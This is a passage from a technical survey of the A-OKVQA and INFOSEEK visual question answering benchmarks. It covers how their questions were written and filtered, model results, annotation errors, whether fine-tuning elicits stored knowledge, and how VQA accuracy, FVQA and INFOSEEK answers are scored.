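Unlike OK-VQA, A-OKVQA (Augmented OK-VQA) includes a written reason for each answer. Schwenk and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on OK-VQA, again used photographs from COCO, but Marino and colleagues note that the two datasets share no question-image pairs.

Schwenk and colleagues thought that OK-VQA's questions were "still biased towards simple lookup knowledge", such as the capital of a country, and that most needed little reasoning. The evidence for the lookup bias is mixed. Jain and colleagues, whom they cite on this point, found that 18% of the questions require detecting an object and then reasoning over an outside source. Another 7% require only reading text in the picture, 12% ask for opinion or speculation, and the other 63% follow no clear pattern. Some of that 63% may also be lookups, but the count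 does not show that lookups dominate.

### Writing and filtering the questions

Schwenk and colleagues chose photographs with more than three objects, because crowded scenes make it easier to write questions that need outside knowledge. They then collected questions in five steps:

1. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, took a qualification test. They had to write questions that required the image, needed commonsense or specialised knowledge, took some thought beyond recognising an object, and differed from earlier questions. In all, 437 workers contributed.
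2. Each worker saw four similar photographs at a time, such as several baseball games, and wrote questions for two of them. Seeing similar scenes together discouraged workers from repeating themselves.
3. Before moving on, the worker had to look at the five most similar questions already in the database. Schwenk and colleagues asked workers to rewrite close matches but did not enforce a minimum difference.
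4. Pythia, a model trained on ordinary VQA questions, attempted each question. Schwenk and colleagues removed those it answered correctly.
5. Three other workers reviewed each remaining question, which stayed only if a majority agreed that it met the criteria.

This process removed 37,687 (60%) of the questions that the qualified workers wrote and left 24,903. Most of the rejected questions asked for a common object, a count or a colour, or could be answered without the picture.

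The Pythia step removes questions that one older model could answer, whether or not they need knowledge. It can therefore remove a good question that Pythia got right by luck, and keep one that Pythia got wrong but that only requires looking carefully. Some simple questions passed all five steps, such as "What is the frequent vehicle on this pictured street?", whose answer, "motorcycle", only requires recognising motorcycles.

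### Options, free answers and rationales

The worker who wrote each question also gave the correct answer and three wrong ones, which make up the four options for the multiple-choice test. Nine other people then answered the question in their own words, bringing the number of free-form answers to ten for the direct-answer test. Workers also wrote three rationales per question, each explaining in one or two sentences why the answer is correct, including any necessary facts that the image doesn't show.

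One question shows an old man sitting in a small vehicle and asks, "What does the man who sits have trouble doing?" The options are riding, breathing, walking and magic, and the answer is walking. According to the rationale, the vehicle is for people who cannot use their legs properly. This is outside knowledge because neither the picture nor the question explains the vehicle's purpose. The reasoning step is to infer from the man's use of the vehicle that he probably has trouble walking. A model could fail because it does not know the vehicle's purpose or because it does not apply that knowledge to the man. A fact triple of the kind used in FVQA could record the vehicle's purpose but not the inference about the man.

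Rationales are free text, with no labels separating knowledge from reasoning. Some also depend on the answer options. In an example that Schwenk and colleagues publish with the dataset, a man stands by some bags on a street, and the question asks whether he is waiting for a skateboarder, a train, a delivery or a cab. The rationale supports "cab" by elimination, since trains don't run on the street, people don't bring luggage to wait for a delivery, and the skateboarder is already there. Without the options, he could just as well be waiting for a bus or a friend.

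Other rationales add almost nothing to the answer. *Towards a Unified Model for Generating Answers and Explanations* (Whitehouse, Weyde and Madhyastha, 2023) reproduces a question about why people are lining up near a plane. The answer is "boarding", and one of the three rationales is "The people are boarding."

### What counts as knowledge

Schwenk and colleagues had annotators label 1,000 random test questions by which of four types of knowledge each requires. They published the share of each type as a chart. The percentages below fit the accuracy scores they report for each type, and Lin and colleagues also put the knowledge-base share at 18%.

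| Type | Example of the knowledge | Share | A question that every tested model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | Muted colours are associated with the 1950s | 43.7% | What body part is he using to maintain balance most effectively? (arms) |
| Commonsense, about social behaviour | Many donuts being made in a cart are probably for sale | 35.8% | Which position will the red jacket most likely finish in? (fourth) |
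| Knowledge base | Hot dogs were invented in Austria | 17.7% | What was the name of the first cloned type of this animal? (Dolly) |
| Physical | Shaded areas are cooler than other areas | 2.8% | What makes those chairs easy to carry? (foldable) |

Visual and commonsense questions together make up almost 80% of the sample. Schwenk and colleagues acknowledge that some questions can belong to either type.

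Nearly all adults have most of the knowledge these questions need, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks it. The red-jacket question, for example, requires knowing that racers often finish in roughly their current order. A model that answers "third" has more likely miscounted the racers than failed to learn this. By contrast, a model that recognises the sheep in the cloned-animal question but cannot answer "Dolly" has failed to produce a specific fact.

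Text-only benchmarks have the same problem of mixed content. *Dialectical language model evaluation* (2023) quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who found that most commonsense benchmarks involve substantial amounts of "what is clearly common knowledge" and that many also include obscure encyclopedic facts. *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (2024), which builds on Davis's distinction, estimates that 27% of the questions in CommonsenseQA and 56% of those in CommonsenseQA 2.0 test common, encyclopedic or expert knowledge rather than common sense. Language models scored four to seven points lower on the questions that did need common sense, so the mixture affects the overall score.

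A-OKVQA's average score can hide differences in the same way. *VLC-BERT* (2022) describes a system that gives a model automatically generated commonsense statements. These don't help with A-OKVQA or OK-VQA questions like "Where was this food invented?" or "What does this sign say?", so an average over all questions obscures the system's gains on the rest. The paper therefore also reports scores on a subset that excludes questions with named entities, numbers, dates or directions.

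### The 2022 results and the masked rationale

Schwenk and colleagues tested models that receive both the image and the question. Each model in the table below was trained on A-OKVQA's training questions before testing. The multiple-choice column gives the percentage of correct choices, and the direct-answer column gives VQA accuracy.

| Test set | Multiple choice | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 40.1 | 21.9 |
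| LXMERT | 41.6 | 25.9 |
| KRISP | 42.2 | 27.1 |
| ClipCap | 51.4 | 25.9 |
| GPV-2 | 53.7 | 40.7 |
| GPV-2 with a human rationale, answer masked | 58.3 | 43.9 |
| GPV-2 with a full human rationale | 67.2 | 51.7 |

GPV-2 was the best model that worked without human help. It combines image features with the language model T5, and its earlier training covered captioning, question answering, locating objects, and web images of 10,000 visual concepts. Schwenk and colleagues suggest that this wide range of concepts explains its lead.

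In the last two rows, GPV-2 also received one human-written rationale for each test question. The full rationale raised its multiple-choice score by 13.5 points, but many rationales contain the answer, so the model could copy it. The masked condition replaces each occurrence of the answer with a placeholder. Without the answer stated, the rationales still raised scores by 4.6 points on multiple choice and 3.2 on direct answers, about a third of the full gain in each case.

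The mask does not separate the two effects cleanly. It leaves in synonyms and near-paraphrases, such as the phrase about people who cannot use their legs, which still strongly suggests "walking". It can also delete useful evidence. For the question "How many people will dine at this table?", the answer is "one", and the rationale is that there is only one cup of water and one main dish. Masking "one" removes the observation that makes this rationale useful. Because a rationale can describe what is in the picture, as this one does, the gain that remains after masking combines help with seeing, knowing and reasoning, and does not measure missing knowledge alone.

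In a separate experiment, GPT-3, a language model that cannot see images, chose the correct option for 45.4% of validation questions when given a human caption of the picture and 56.7% when given a human rationale. Rationales therefore contain useful information that captions lack, although some of this gain must come from rationales that state the answer. Rationales written by the ClipCap model gave no similar gain. GPT-3 scored 43.8% on the test set with them and 43.6% with machine-written captions.

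### Scores by answer frequency and knowledge type

Direct-answer scores depended heavily on how often the correct answer had appeared in the training data, as these figures from Schwenk and colleagues show.

| Times the answer appeared in training | 1–5 | 11–20 | 51–100 | More than 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 0.00 | 4.29 | 20.18 | 34.31 |
| KRISP | 0.00 | 6.34 | 21.78 | 35.22 |
| ClipCap | 4.71 | 9.10 | 25.93 | 33.99 |
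| GPV-2 | 10.16 | 22.60 | 38.40 | 44.69 |

LXMERT and KRISP choose from a fixed list of answers that appeared at least twice in training, so a score of zero on the rarest answers reflects the list and the lack of examples more than missing knowledge of the subject. ClipCap and GPV-2 can write any answer, yet their scores also fall steeply for rare answers. Rare answers may belong to harder questions, but the pattern also suggests that part of each model's score came from learning which answers are common in the dataset. 82.7% of test questions have a correct answer that appears among the training options.

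The direct-answer scores on the 1,000 labelled questions differ by knowledge type.

| | Visual | Commonsense | Knowledge base | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 26.55 | 24.30 | 19.96 | 29.76 |
| KRISP | 26.09 | 26.63 | 20.72 | 39.29 |
| ClipCap | 33.41 | 27.19 | 16.57 | 30.95 |
| GPV-2 | 41.19 | 39.76 | 25.24 | 44.05 |

All six models in the analysis scored lowest on knowledge-base questions, but these questions have little effect on the overall average. If GPV-2 had doubled its score on them to about 50, its average over the sample would have risen by about 4.5 points.

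Schwenk and colleagues point out that KRISP, which uses a network of stored facts, beat similar models on knowledge-base and physical questions, but the samples are too small to support much of a conclusion. KRISP's lead over ViLBERT on knowledge-base questions is less than one point, or little more than one question out of about 177. Its lead on physical questions is almost ten points, but that is fewer than three questions out of about 28.

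### The questions no model solved

The six models all got the same 30.96% of the test questions wrong and the same 5.85% right. An answer counted as correct if it matched any of the ten human answers, which is a generous criterion. The models also differed in which questions they failed. GPV-2 missed 29.2% of the questions that GPT-3 with ClipCap's rationales, the weakest of the six, got right. An oracle that picked the best of the six answers to each question would have scored 56.87, compared with 40.7 for GPV-2 alone.

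Some of the unsolved questions need knowledge or reasoning that the models lacked, but others may have no settled answer. Whitehouse and colleagues estimated human agreement by taking one of the ten answers at random and scoring it against the other nine. The average was 57.29, a more realistic reference point for direct answers than 100. Their model scored 56.14 on the test set's direct answers and 63.26 on multiple choice. They also found wrong answers in the dataset, questions that do not need the image, and typing errors such as "house" for "horse".

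The 2022 scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o chose the correct option 89.6% of the time when it answered immediately and 90.1% when it reasoned first. The paper also reports errors in the training annotations. One question asks what part of the body Dr. Eng works on, and the annotated answer is "heart", although the sign in the photograph identifies her as a dentist. If the test questions contain similar errors, models lose points for correct answers, and differences between the top-scoring models become hard to interpret.

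Researchers still use the dataset mainly in its multiple-choice form. *Patch-wise semantic enrichment via residual rotation for vision-language models* (2026), for example, tests small models on 1,000 of its questions. Scores also depend on which questions researchers use. According to its documentation, EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, uses the validation questions by default, and these were easier for the 2022 models. GPV-2 scored 60.3% on them and 53.7% on the test set, so a new validation score should be compared with the 60.3%.

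## INFOSEEK: questions about specific buildings, species and objects

Most A-OKVQA questions require knowledge that nearly every adult has. Chen and colleagues built INFOSEEK to test facts that a person would normally have to look up, such as who designed a particular bridge or how much a species of bird weighs. They judged that 95.6% of its questions require such knowledge, compared with 29.2% of OK-VQA's.

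Two earlier datasets had similar aims. K-VQA covers only people, so it cannot test knowledge of buildings or animals. ViQuAE attaches photographs to existing trivia questions, and the wording often reveals the subject, as in "Who betrayed him for 30 pieces of silver?" PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model that cannot see images, answered 31.5% of ViQuAE's test questions correctly, while the best system that used the images answered 22.1%.

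INFOSEEK's questions refer to their subject only as "this building" or "this bird", so a model has to identify it from the photograph. The photographs come from nine existing collections of landmarks, animals, food, aircraft and other things. *Open-domain Visual Entity Recognition* (2023) introduced OVEN, the dataset that supplies their labels and links them to Wikipedia entries. Unlike OK-VQA, INFOSEEK therefore records which entity each question is about.

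### The human-written questions

Thirty trained annotators produced the smaller part of the dataset, 8,931 questions about 806 entities, in three steps:

1. A writer saw pictures of an entity, a description of about 15 words and the section titles of its Wikipedia article. The writer then wrote three to five questions out of curiosity, without seeing the answers.
2. A different annotator read the article and copied out the shortest satisfactory answer, along with the sentence that contained it. This annotator also marked the answer as a date, a number or a "string", meaning a name or other words.
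3. Three expert annotators removed bad questions, corrected answers and checked the photographs. If a picture showed several buildings, they reworded the question to specify one.

The rules barred yes/no questions, questions about colour or shape, and questions that named the entity. Hiding the article from the writers put them in the same position as a curious visitor who doesn't know the answer. Someone who has just read that Antonio Barluzzi designed a church tends to write a question that fits that sentence and borrows its words.

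Chen and colleagues dropped every question whose answer was not in the Wikipedia article. The remaining questions may reflect real curiosity, but they cover only information found in Wikipedia. Experts checked 200 of the answers against the articles and found that 95% were correct.

### The questions generated from Wikidata

The larger part, built from Wikidata, has about 1.35 million questions on 11,481 entities. Wikidata is a database that stores facts as triples like those in FVQA. Chen and colleagues selected 300 relations, such as "country of origin", and annotators wrote one or two question templates for each. Each template has a blank for the kind of thing in the picture and, if the answer is a number, another for the unit.

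One of the resulting training questions, shown in a sample on the dataset-sharing website Hugging Face, is about the mineral cinnabar. Its Wikidata triple is (cinnabar, Mohs hardness, 2.0–2.5), where Mohs hardness is a scale of how easily a mineral can be scratched. Filling the blank with "material" gives "What is the mohs' hardness of this material?" The software then attaches a photograph of cinnabar and stores 2.0 to 2.5 as the accepted range. To answer, a model must recognise the mineral and know its hardness.

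INFOSEEK can pair the same question with any number of cinnabar photographs, and the sample of about a hundred rows contains three such photographs. The dataset averages almost 120 questions per entity, so its 1.35 million questions test far fewer separate facts than that total suggests.

INFOSEEK kept a question only if its answer also appeared in the entity's Wikipedia article. Developers almost always train language models on Wikipedia, so a model has probably seen the fact in training. In a check of 200 questions, the article contained the answer to 97% of them.

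The second step thinned out the most common kinds of question. Let P be the share of all triples that combine a given relation with a given category of entity, such as the country of a building, and let P′ be the average share over all such combinations. The software removed each triple with probability

d = 1 − √min(1, P′/P)

A combination four times as common as the average has P′/P = 1/4, so the software removed half of its triples (d = 1 − 1/2). It removed no triples from combinations rarer than average. The same method evened out the answers within each relation, so a model gains less from learning the most common answer.

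Chen and colleagues inspected 500 generated questions and judged at most 1.2% to be incorrect. The sample on Hugging Face suggests that they undercounted the errors. Two of its questions are about how many days an African elephant's pregnancy lasts, and the only correct answer listed is 21 to 23, although it lasts about 22 months. Another question is what cinnabar is named after, with "cinnabar" as the answer, and one about an orangutan begins "for the island in the image".

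People could also answer some of the generated questions without looking anything up. Questions in the sample include what powers a kite (wind power) and where an Indian rhinoceros usually lives (forest). Many of the "entities" are general categories, such as cattle or cycling, and the database's facts about them are often common knowledge.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entity Recognition*, object that datasets of this type use the picture only to identify an entity, after which a system can discard the picture. The cinnabar question fits that description, since someone who knows the mineral's name no longer needs the photograph. This is a limitation in a test of visual reasoning, but such simplicity is partly an advantage when testing world knowledge, as it was in FVQA.

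### Unseen questions and unseen entities

Chen and colleagues let models train on 934,048 of the generated questions and then test on others. A model could do well on such a test by memorising facts during this training, which would reveal nothing about what it knew beforehand. They therefore divided the test questions into two groups:

- **Unseen Question.** The entity appears in the training set, but with other questions. A model might train on a dog breed's weight and then have to give its country of origin.
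- **Unseen Entity.** The entity does not appear in the training set at all.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies a and b on the two groups, 2ab/(a + b), which is closer to the lower accuracy than to the higher one. A model that did well only on familiar entities would therefore get a low overall score.

The division stops a model from copying most answers from the training set, but related facts can still help. The training sample includes two questions about the Abyssinian cat, one on its country of origin and one on what it is named after, and the answer to both is "Ethiopian Empire". If one were in the training set and the other in the test set, memorising the first would help with the second. Questions about unseen entities are a stricter test because they rule this out. However, they come from the same 300 relations, so a model can still learn from training which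 answers are typical for each relation.

The two test conditions, No-KB and With-KB, also differ in their training data. Under No-KB, models train on images, questions and answers. Chen and colleagues wanted to know how much knowledge a model had stored during its original training, or pre-training, and how well it could use that knowledge after training on these examples. With-KB adds the name of the entity to each training question, so that a system can learn to identify entities before consulting Wikipedia. At test time, systems in both conditions receive only the image and the question.

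The No-KB condition follows earlier work on text. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) had language models answer questions without any accompanying passage after fine-tuning, a short period of further training. The paper argues that this fine-tuning requires a model to retrieve information it learned in pre-training.

### The 2023 results without a knowledge base

PaLI-17B and PaLI-X are Google models with 17 and 55 billion parameters, pre-trained on a billion pairs of images and text. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned both, along with the smaller BLIP2 and InstructBLIP, on INFOSEEK's training questions. PaLM received five worked examples but no image or fine-tuning. The first row of the table shows the score for always giving the most common training answer to similarly worded questions.

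| Score out of 100 | Generated: unseen questions | Generated: unseen entities | Generated: overall | Human-written: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 3.9 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| PaLM, without the image | 5.1 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| BLIP2 | 14.5 | 13.3 | 13.9 | 9.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 14.3 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 9.9 |
| PaLI-17B | 20.7 | 16.0 | 18.1 | 8.2 |
| PaLI-X | 23.5 | 20.8 | 22.1 | 10.8 |

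The four models that saw the images scored between 54.7 and 66.1 on OK-VQA. On the human-written INFOSEEK questions, the best of them beat PaLM, which had no image, by only about five points. On the human-written questions about unseen entities, PaLI-17B scored 5.9 and PaLM 6.6, so a score of about 6 on this part is no evidence that a model recognised anything. This comparison doesn't show that the image was useless to PaLI-17B, because PaLM is a much larger language model.

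The two parts also rank the models differently. PaLI-17B scores four points higher than BLIP2 on the generated questions but one point lower on the human-written ones, partly because the mix of answers differs. Dates, which are hard to answer correctly, make up 26.8% of the human-written part but only about 5% of the generated test questions. The table below breaks down accuracy on the generated validation questions, with a small tolerance for dates and numbers.

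| Percentage correct | Unseen questions: dates | Numbers | Names and other words | Unseen entities: dates | Numbers | Names and other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, without the image | 0 | 11.4 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 11.0 | 2.7 |
| BLIP2 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 18.5 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 17.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 7.9 | 7.5 | 17.8 | 6.6 | 8.2 | 16.1 |
| PaLI-17B | 3.8 | 18.4 | 27.4 | 1.0 | 14.8 | 18.2 |
| PaLI-X | 7.7 | 16.1 | 30.0 | 8.1 | 17.2 | 24.8 |

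PaLM answered 11% of the numerical questions correctly without seeing the images. A question about a bird's wingspan in centimetres has a limited range of sensible answers, so some guesses are close enough to count as correct. BLIP2 scored lower than PaLM even with the images. PaLI-X's 16 or 17% on numerical questions is only five or six points above what PaLM achieved by guessing, while its lead on questions answered with names is more than 20 points.

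The different mix of answer types explains only part of the drop on human-written questions. With the human-written mix but the same accuracy on each type, PaLI-X would have scored about 20 on unseen questions, but it scored 12.9. The remaining gap must come from the questions themselves. Chen and colleagues suggest, when discussing PaLM, that human-written questions ask for rarer details, which are harder to memorise. The generated questions also share their templates with the training set, so the models were trained on the same wording.

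### Did fine-tuning bring out knowledge the models already had?

Before fine-tuning on INFOSEEK, both PaLI models scored close to zero. Afterwards they scored 18.1 and 22.1 overall, and 16.0 and 20.8 on entities that were not in the training set. Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning elicits knowledge, meaning that it lets the models use facts they had already learned in pre-training. The training questions cannot have taught a model who designed a building that does not appear in them.

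According to the INFOSEEK paper, PaLI-X needed only a small amount of training to "fully awaken its capabilities". It trained for 800 steps of 128 examples, about 102,000 in total, which is roughly a ninth of the training set. PaLI-17B trained on 1.28 million examples, more than one full pass through the data, and BLIP2 on only 6,400.

However, the models may have gained points on unseen entities simply by learning what kind of answer to give or how to guess better from what is visible in the picture.

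#### Learning the form of an answer

The language models in PaLI had no instruction tuning, which is training on examples of requests and suitable responses. The PaLI models may have scored close to zero because they did not respond with short factual answers, regardless of what they knew. BLIP2, whose language model had instruction tuning, scored 11.3 on the generated questions without any INFOSEEK training.

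InstructBLIP tends to answer more vaguely than BLIP2, as in the Lake Como example, and Chen and colleagues blame this for its lower score before fine-tuning, 7.4 against 11.3. Asked who designed a bridge by Thomas Telford, BLIP2 answered "john nash" and InstructBLIP answered "architect". Both are wrong, but "architect" is too vague to be the right answer for any bridge. *Enhancing Visual Question Answering with Multimodal LLMs via Chain-of-Question Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also reports a lower score for InstructBLIP in versions with a smaller language model, 8.1 against 12.5.

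Fine-tuning on INFOSEEK nearly closed the gap, with InstructBLIP scoring 13.7 and BLIP2 13.9. This training also left the language model frozen, so it could not have added facts to that part of the model. InstructBLIP's six-point gain is good evidence that its earlier score understated what it could do.

Fine-tuning can teach a model the form of an answer and still elicit what it already knows, because a model that has learned to reply with an architect's name still has to get the name from somewhere. Experiments on text-only models support this. In *60 Data Points are Sufficient to Fine-Tune LLMs for Question-Answering*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) first measured how well a model remembered each fact by having it complete 21 different sentences, such as "Painblanc is located in", ten times each and counting how often the right answer appeared. Then they fine-tuned it on question-and-answer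 examples.

Sixty training examples were enough for good performance, and hundreds more did not help. After training on 60 facts it already knew well, LLaMA-3-8B correctly answered 91.5% of test questions about facts it had produced more than three-quarters of the time before training, but only 0.2% of questions about facts it had never produced. So brief fine-tuning taught the model how to respond but added almost no facts outside the training examples.

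Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) ran a similar test in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, using facts that are almost impossible to guess. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to match 400 biological terms to their codes in a database, such as "nucleus" to GO:0005634. Of 379 other terms that the model initially got wrong, only 22 (5.8%) became correct at any point in 20 rounds of training. Most of these gains came from about 40 terms whose codes the model had produced at least once in 50 attempts before this training.

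Fine-tuning also introduced errors. Of the 43 codes the model knew at the start, it got 24 wrong at some point, mostly ones outside the training set. A No-KB score after fine-tuning may therefore miss some facts the model could have produced before.

#### Guessing from what is visible

The country a building is in, unlike a database code, can often be guessed from the building's appearance. Such guessing could explain the most striking example that Chen and colleagues give, which is Amberd, a medieval fortress in Armenia that is not in INFOSEEK's training set. When asked which country Amberd is in, BLIP2 was right for 2 of 11 photographs before fine-tuning and for 10 of 11 afterwards.

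BLIP2 may have seen Amberd on the web in pre-training and learned from INFOSEEK to use that memory. But the training set also includes other places in Armenia, some of which Chen and colleagues show next to the Amberd photographs. BLIP2 could have learned to associate stone buildings in that kind of landscape with the answer "Armenia", and so answered correctly without knowing that the fortress was Amberd. The 11 photographs are not enough to tell which explanation is right, since they all test one fact about one place.

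*Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (2025) asked models to explain where they thought pictures were taken and sorted the clues into 12 categories, including recognisable landmarks, architecture, vegetation, road signs and written language. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Where on Earth?*, built a test with 500 multiple-choice questions about the country shown in a panorama. Models scored up to 42.7% higher in some regions than in others, so how much such clues help a model probably depends on where the building is.

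A sizeable share of INFOSEEK is open to this kind of guess. Of 95 validation questions displayed on Hugging Face, 11 ask for a country. Others have answers that a building's style may reveal, such as "Chinese architecture" and "Inca Empire". Some of the country questions are about animals and aircraft, for which the background helps less.

Dates are harder to guess, because a building's style rarely narrows its construction to within a year or so. After fine-tuning, PaLI-17B got 1.0% of dates right for unseen entities, compared with 18.2% of names and other words. PaLM got 4.6% of the dates right without seeing the image. Much of PaLI-17B's gain may have come from good guesses, although the model may also just have stored fewer dates than names. PaLI-X got 8.1% of the dates right, which suggests that it recalled some specific facts.

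#### Thirty new photographs

Chen and colleagues also took 30 photographs of things outside the INFOSEEK training set and asked 90 questions about them. The photographs had never been on the internet, so they could not have been in any model's pre-training data. PaLI-17B answered 20 questions correctly (22.2%) and PaLI-X answered 35 (38.9%). In one example, PaLI-17B and PaLI-X gave the correct year for a painting, 1884, while BLIP2 answered 1887. In another, PaLI-X and BLIP2 gave the correct founding year for a fashion brand, 1854, while PaLI-17B answered 1915.

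These two examples are better evidence of recall than Amberd, because exact years are hard to infer from appearance. But the test is small, and the researchers chose the subjects. PaLI-X's score is well above its 22.1 on the generated test questions, so the new subjects may be better known than the usual ones. There are also no scores for the same questions without the image or for the PaLI models before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how many answers were guesses.

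The elicitation claim is therefore probably partly right. Fine-tuning cannot have supplied the facts about unseen entities, and the text-only experiments make it likely that many of the correct answers were already in the weights. How many is unknown, because Chen and colleagues did not test what the PaLI models could answer before fine-tuning, for example by sampling many answers to each question as Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi did.

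### Testing models without fine-tuning

Most multimodal models are now instruction-tuned before release, and researchers often test them on INFOSEEK without further training. *OpenVLHarness* (2026) reports scores of 29.2 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 33.2 for Qwen3-VL-32B when they answer directly without tools. These models can already give short factual answers, so fine-tuning matters less than it did for PaLI.

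Refusals can lower a model's score, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer even if the model could have named the subject. *OpenVLHarness* notes that GPT-5's direct scores across the paper's 11 benchmarks are lower partly because the model refuses some questions about identity.

Scoring rules can have a similar effect. *Ground Then Rank* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B without retrieval and reported an overall score of 25.5. On unseen questions, the model scored 35.5 on names and other words, 10.9 on dates and 0.0 on numbers. A model that knew nothing about the entities should still have guessed some numbers correctly, as PaLM did. The zero more likely comes from how the model wrote its numbers or from the scoring, which used VQA accuracy for numbers instead of INFOSEEK's accepted ranges.

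## How answers are scored

All four datasets score an answer by comparing it with reference answers. They differ in how many references each question has and how closely an answer must match them, so scores aren't directly comparable across datasets.

### VQA accuracy

OK-VQA and the direct-answer half of A-OKVQA use VQA accuracy, a measure that comes from the original VQA dataset, where ten people answered each question. If x of the ten annotators gave the same answer as the model, the score is

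accuracy = min(x / 3, 1)

An answer earns full marks if it matches the answers of at least three annotators. The score depends only on this agreement, so a wrong answer that three annotators gave also earns full marks.

The official scoring program also averages the score over all ten ways of choosing nine of the ten annotators, according to VQA's *Results Format Overview*. This is meant to make machine scores comparable with human ones, since a person's answer can only be compared with the other nine. If two annotators gave the model's answer, the score is 1/3 in the two subsets that leave one of them out and 2/3 in the eight that include both. The average is (2 × 1/3 + 8 × 2/3) / 10 = 0.6. *The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (2018) lists the averaged scores, which the table shows beside the simple ones.

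| Annotators who gave the answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Averaged version | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |

OK-VQA has only five answers per question and counts each one twice, so x is always even. An answer that one annotator gave has x = 2 and scores 0.67 by the simple formula or 0.6 by the averaged one. An answer that two annotators gave has x = 4 and scores 1 by both. The choice of formula therefore matters only for answers that a single annotator gave. If 10% of a system's answers matched only one annotator, the simple formula would score the system about 0.7 points higher than the averaged one, enough to change the ranking of two systems with close scores.

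When a question has several reasonable answers, the score depends on how the annotators split. Marino and colleagues point out that their question about how many chromosomes people have is ambiguous, because it could mean single chromosomes or pairs, and annotators gave both answers. If three of the five wrote "46" and two wrote "23", either answer would score 1. If four wrote "46" and one wrote "23", then "23" would score only 0.6, although it would be just as good an answer. "23 pairs" is clearer than either, but it would score 0 unless an annotator had written exactly that.

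A score of 0.6 on one question means that the annotators disagreed, not that the model knew part of the fact. An overall score of 60 could come from a system that gives the majority answer to 60% of questions and is wrong on the rest, or from one that always picks an answer that only one annotator gave.

### Cleaning and stemming

Before comparing answers, the official program converts the text to lower case, removes articles and full stops, turns number words into digits and replaces most other punctuation with spaces. "The Teddy Bear." becomes "teddy bear", and "two" becomes "2". But it keeps all other words, so "It is a teddy bear." becomes "it is teddy bear", which doesn't match "teddy bear".

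Marino and colleagues also applied Porter stemming, which reduces words to a stem, so that answers differing only in number or verb form count as the same. For example, "skiing" and "skis" both become "ski". The stems aren't always real words. The algorithm turns "pony" into "poni", so version 1.0 of OK-VQA contains the answer "poni tail". According to *Image Captioning for Effective Use of Language Models*, version 1.1 uses a different stemming algorithm and has a more coherent set of answers.

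The odd spellings matter most for models that write their own answers. A model that picks from a list of training answers can learn "poni tail" as a label, but a model that writes "pony tail" gets no credit unless the scorer stems its answer the same way. Scores on the two versions are therefore not strictly comparable. *Image Captioning for Effective Use of Language Models* lists a system called RVL at 39.0 on version 1.0 and KRISP at 38.9 on version 1.1, but the 0.1 gap doesn't show that RVL is better.

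### FVQA: exact match and word similarity

FVQA's main score counts only exact matches with its single reference answer. Wang and colleagues also report a more lenient measure based on Wu-Palmer similarity, which compares the positions of two words in a tree of categories. The usual formula is

similarity(a, b) = 2 × depth(c) / (depth(a) + depth(b))

where c is the narrowest category that contains both words. In WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in such a tree, "dog" and "cat" are both at depth 14 and their narrowest shared category, "carnivore", is at depth 12. Their similarity is 2 × 12 / (14 + 14) = 0.86. Wang and colleagues describe the rule as accepting any answer whose similarity to the reference exceeds a threshold, and they use thresholds of 0.9 and 0.0. At 0.9, "dog" is still wrong when the reference is "cat".

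| Score out of 100 | Exact match | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network given only the question | 10.45 | 15.82 | 51.45 |
| Query method | 56.91 | 59.67 | 72.34 |
| People | 77.99 | 82.47 | 87.30 |

If the 0.0 threshold worked as described, almost any noun would count as correct, because all nouns in the tree share a root. The scores are too low for that, so answers probably received partial credit equal to their similarity to the correct answer. A system would then score 0.86 for answering "dog" to "Which animal in this image is able to climb trees?", even though the question tests whether it can tell the dog from the cat. The network that never saw the image gained 41 points under this measure and people gained only 9, which suggests that the measure mostly rewards guesses in the right general category.

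### A-OKVQA: two formats

In the multiple-choice format, the score is the percentage of questions answered correctly. Schwenk and colleagues' random baseline scored 25.36% on the test set, close to the 25% expected with four options. In the direct-answer format, choosing randomly from a list of common answers scored 0.06 out of 100.

A simple correction for guessing assumes that the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest. Its score is then s = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (s − 0.25)/0.75. GPV-2's 53.7% on the test set gives k = 38%, close to its direct-answer score of 40.7. But this overstates k if the model can rule out some options without knowing the answer. In the question about what the man in the small vehicle has trouble doing, one of the options is "magic", which a model can rule out without knowing anything about the vehicle. If it could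 always rule out one option, it would guess correctly a third of the time, and the same 53.7% would give k = 31%.

Many of the 2022 models wrote an answer or picked one from a larger list instead of choosing among the options directly. Schwenk and colleagues then used word vectors to find the option closest in meaning to that answer. Listing the options in GPT-3's prompt instead lowered its score. If a model had answered "standing" to the question about the man, the nearest option might well have been "walking", in which case the same answer would have been right in the multiple-choice format and probably wrong in the direct-answer one.

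### INFOSEEK: aliases, tolerances and ranges

INFOSEEK has a different rule for each type of answer. Unlike in OK-VQA, matching any single reference earns full marks.

| Answer type | Rule | Reference | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and other words | Exact match with any listed alias | United States of America | USA | America's government |
| Dates | Within one year | 1955 | 1954 | 1957 |
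| Numbers, single value | Within the reference range, or within 10% of a single reference value | 10 cm | 9.5 | 12 |
| Numbers, given as a range | Overlap of at least 50% | 9–11 cm | 9–10 | 10–12 |

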